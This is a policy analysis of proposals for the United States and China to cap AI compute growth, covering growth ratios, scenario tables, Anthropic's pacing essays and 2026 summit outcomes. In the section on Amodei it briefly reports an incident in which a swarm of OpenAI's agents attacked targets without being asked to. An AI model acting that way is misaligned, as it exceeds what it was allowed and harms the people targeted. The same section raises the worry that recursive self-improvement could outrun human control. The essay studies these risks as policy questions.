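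A matched percentage cap would hold the ratio between the two stocks steady but make the follower's lag in years much longer, which is a stronger objection for the follower than the widening absolute gap. If both stocks grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measures for the world, the follower would have as much compute as the leader has today in about two years. At 30% a year, it would need more than seven. Chinese leaders could object to the cap the way Japanese naval officers objected to the Washington treaty's fixed ratio.

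Equal additions of compute would be of little use to China unless it could also get the chips. Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, so China would probably have to import most of the chips needed to double its compute. The United States would have to license exports of chips that it now withholds, so its promise to slow down would also commit it to helping a rival catch up.

A compromise could let the leader grow by 20% a year and the follower by 50%. After one year they would have 84 and 15 units, a ratio of 5.6, and after five years the ratio would be about 2.3. The parties could stop the convergence at a ratio agreed in advance, but they would have to negotiate that ratio.

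Neither formula works for smaller AI powers. A country with 1 unit could add only 0.3 under equal percentages, which would shut it out of the industry. If 20 such countries could each add 10 units a year, they would add 200 a year, two and a half times what the two large powers started with. Drafters would probably exempt countries below some threshold, and would then have to stop American and Chinese companies from building there instead.

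A small state would have little reason to fear being overtaken by a rival that was already far ahead, so it would care less about the reassurance of an American or Chinese cap than about access to chips. It could also choose between suppliers. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. If the two large powers agreed on a cap without consulting such countries, those countries might see the agreement as a cartel that kept compute scarce and expensive.

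### How wide a gap would the cap freeze?

The 7-to-1 ratio in the example is close to today's, but a cap would freeze or change whatever ratio existed when it began. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note dated 2 December 2026 from the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how the ratio might develop. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms.

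In one scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the largest US cloud companies. The United States has 7 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027. By 2030 the ratio falls to 5, or to 3 if China also expands its own chip production. In the other scenario, the US government blocks smuggling and unlicensed rentals and withdraws export licences for Nvidia's H200. This raises the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. By 2030 it reaches 17 if Chinese production expands slowly, but falls to 5 if it expands quickly. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely.

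These figures show why the timing of an agreement would be contentious. Suppose strict controls had produced a ratio of 12 by the end of 2027, and the two governments then considered a cap that held both to the same percentage growth. Chinese leaders who expected their chip industry to disappoint should accept, because a ratio frozen at 12 is better for them than one that rises to 17. If they expected the industry to succeed, they should refuse and wait for the ratio to fall to 5. American leaders have the opposite interests, so if each government is optimistic about its own side, neither wants to sign.

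Each government would also have a reason to improve its position before the talks. Washington could tighten export controls first so that the cap would freeze a larger lead, while Beijing could delay until its factories were producing more chips.

The scenarios can also be used to estimate roughly what an American cap would do if China ignored it. The table below extends Rhodium's figures and is not part of its note. It assumes that American compute would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year and that a cap applies from 2028 to 2030. After three years, the United States would have 46% of the compute it would have had without a cap if compute were allowed to double each year, and 19% if growth were capped at 50% a year.

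| Scenario | Ratio in 2030 without a cap | If US compute doubles each year | If US compute grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, slow Chinese production | 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Transactional, fast Chinese production | 3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Strict controls, slow Chinese production | 17 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Strict controls, fast Chinese production | 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The mild cap would leave the United States ahead in all four cases. Three years of the severe cap would put it behind in one case and at parity in two others. The danger in the transactional scenario is probably smaller than the table shows, because Chinese firms would be renting some of their compute from American companies whose own growth the cap would limit. The results also depend on how fast American compute would grow without a cap. If it would only have doubled each year, the mild cap would change nothing and the severe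 one would leave the country with 42% of its uncapped compute.

Under strict controls, the 2030 ratio of American to Chinese compute is 17 with slow Chinese production and 5 with fast production. If American compute is the same in both cases, China would have 3.4 times as much with fast production as with slow. A promise to grow no faster than the slow path could therefore reduce China's 2030 compute by 70%, or not reduce it at all. Washington would not know which until years later, and Beijing might not either.

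### Slowing at home while holding China back

In two essays, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most prominent American case for going slower, which combines restraint at home with pressure on China. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its successors, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to control it. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to. He thought an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

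Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes cooperation difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the problem of checking compliance seriously. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training and should not sacrifice the American lead.

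*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable, arguing partly that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. It proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It also repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The speed limits are meant to restrain how AI systems improve themselves, rather than how many chips a country installs.

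In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explained why the company wanted to keep the compute lead. It argues that tighter controls could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months in AI capabilities, and that in a close race companies would release models with fewer safety checks and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also argues that engagement with China on safety would work best when the United States is far ahead, and cites the Chinese government's use of AI for censorship and repression as the reason to worry about who leads.

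Rhodium describes a view that the United States can safely pace itself only if China slows down in parallel, which a growth cap alone would not ensure. Export controls would take the place of the Chinese consent that a matched cap needs. If Chinese compute is not growing quickly, an American slowdown is less dangerous, and an American government might be willing to try one.

Export controls cannot reassure the country they restrain. Anthropic says it hopes for a commanding and expanding lead, and a Chinese official could take that as proof that American pacing was compatible with permanent superiority. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that export controls are primarily about the pursuit of advanced AI and only secondarily about semiconductors. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticises the controls, describes them as an effort to undermine China's chip industry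 and cut its firms off from advanced hardware. Supporters and critics thus agree that the controls are meant to hold China back in AI.

The historical evidence is mixed. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 partly because it could not win an unlimited race, which fits Anthropic's view that a large lead makes a rival willing to negotiate. But the Soviet Union refused for years to halt production of nuclear materials while the United States was far ahead. A large lead also gives the leader less reason to make sacrifices to reassure a rival that can do it little harm.

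Jensen Huang, who resigned as head of Nvidia in November 2026, and other opponents of tighter controls play down recursive self-improvement as another step in normal AI development. According to Rhodium Group, they think controls will make China self-reliant sooner, and that Washington would have more influence if China stayed dependent on American chips. If they are right about self-reliance, strict controls would help produce the fast Chinese expansion in which the ratio falls from 12 to 5. Anthropic sees little evidence that Chinese chipmakers will challenge the American lead.

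Chinese officials discuss AI in terms of cooperation and development. After the Beijing summit in May, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called on China and the United States to work together to promote AI development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Washington in September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). A government can support safeguards without supporting slower construction, and one whose main grievance is access to chips would probably want relief from chip controls before discussing a limit of its own.

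CISS, the international security center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned that rivalry could overshadow the AI dialogue unless both governments brought their actions closer to their stated aims. It also criticised China's lack of a clear public agenda, which left the United States to shape many of the topics. A Chinese official who wanted to propose limits on compute would therefore first have to persuade colleagues to set an agenda.

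### What diplomats agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and AI moved from a side issue to a regular subject. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the May summit in Beijing with putting AI on a more pragmatic footing. The two leaders agreed there to hold a government dialogue on AI.

The White House announced two outcomes of Xi's state visit to Washington in September: a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. However, the Chinese text refers to AI throughout, although the White House had announced that both sides would use Trump's term "super intelligence".

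Berkowitz points out that neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The channel is a confidence-building measure that could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not slow either country's build-out.

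Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the US-China superintelligence dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A two-country cap with inspectors might differ enough from global governance to be acceptable, but it would face the same suspicion.

Three days after the visit ended, Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia together to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page, voluntary pact (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies are to accept four kinds of checks on their work, including reviews by outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. Basu sums up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Trump also backed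 more data centers at the signing, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. A Chinese observer would have found nothing in the pact that restrained American expansion.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the talks included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on basic AI safety guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's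 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

There is no public sign that the leaders discussed limiting the growth of compute at any of these meetings. Chips came up as a trade dispute, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved subjects. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the latest American restrictions. China could also let its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States resume, because the suspension of that ban was due to expire later that month.

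A cap could be meant to avert harms like the threat to cut off minerals. But the dispute is about export controls, and easing those would address it more directly than slowing American construction would. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that Beijing "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". A cap that left the controls in place would address a fear of American superiority but not the complaint that Chinese negotiators raise.

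### Going first, making an offer or signing together

A state that wants a rival to slow down too can cap its own compute growth unconditionally, promise a cap if the rival accepts one, or negotiate a joint cap. The choice affects how much the state risks and how much the rival can learn.

The risk of going first depends on how long the cap lasts. Suppose the leader has 70 units of compute, the follower has 10, and both are growing 2.6-fold a year. If the leader alone limits itself to doubling for a year, its compute advantage falls from 7 times the follower's to 5.4 times. If it does so for six months and then returns to its old rate, the advantage falls to 6.1 times and stays there, and the leader ends up with 88% of the compute it would otherwise have had. This loss would matter more to a state that wanted dominance than to one that did not, but it wouldn't endanger a lead of this size.

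An unconditional step therefore works best if it is short and the state announces its end date in advance. But six months is short for the rival, which would struggle to measure the slowdown from outside and might not have time to adjust its own orders. A year would be easier to verify but would require a greater sacrifice from the leader.

A conditional offer, like Churchill's naval holiday, is weak evidence of restraint, because a state seeking dominance could make one expecting a refusal. The offer would be more convincing if the government first passed the law needed to enforce the cap, because opponents at home would fight that law whether or not the rival agreed.

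If the state promises to lift its cap whenever the rival grows too fast, it also needs a reliable way to measure the rival's growth. Outside estimates are too rough to provide this after a single year, so an automatic trigger would often end the cap even though the rival had kept to it. Averaging over two years, or requiring a meeting before anyone lifted the cap, would reduce false alarms but give a cheating rival more time to gain an advantage.

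A joint cap protects both states from being exploited if inspectors can check it. Scher and colleagues put verification at the center of their draft treaty on AI training because the parties don't trust each other. A joint cap on growth would need similar machinery, and the states would also have to agree whether to limit percentage growth or the absolute amount of compute added. It would also be a weaker signal of intentions than a unilateral step, because a state seeking dominance might sign just to slow its rival. Each side would therefore rely more on the inspectors than on any new belief about the other's aims.

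The United States could hold the growth of its AI compute to a doubling for a year, offer to continue if China responded, and use the time to negotiate a joint cap. This resembles Osgood's plan, in which the rival chooses its own form of response. That freedom would be useful because if China promised to install fewer chips, it would be hard to tell whether it was showing restraint or facing a shortage. China could instead declare the chips it already has, including smuggled ones, or let inspectors count them. The United States would then learn more about China's compute, and China would get slower American growth, which neither could easily get by other means.

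Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators is a small example of a first step that others followed in part. The company acted without waiting for its competitors, and weeks later the White House Accord called for outside evaluators across the industry. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The case offers limited encouragement, because admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than forgoing chips, and the American companies had a president who could bring them together.
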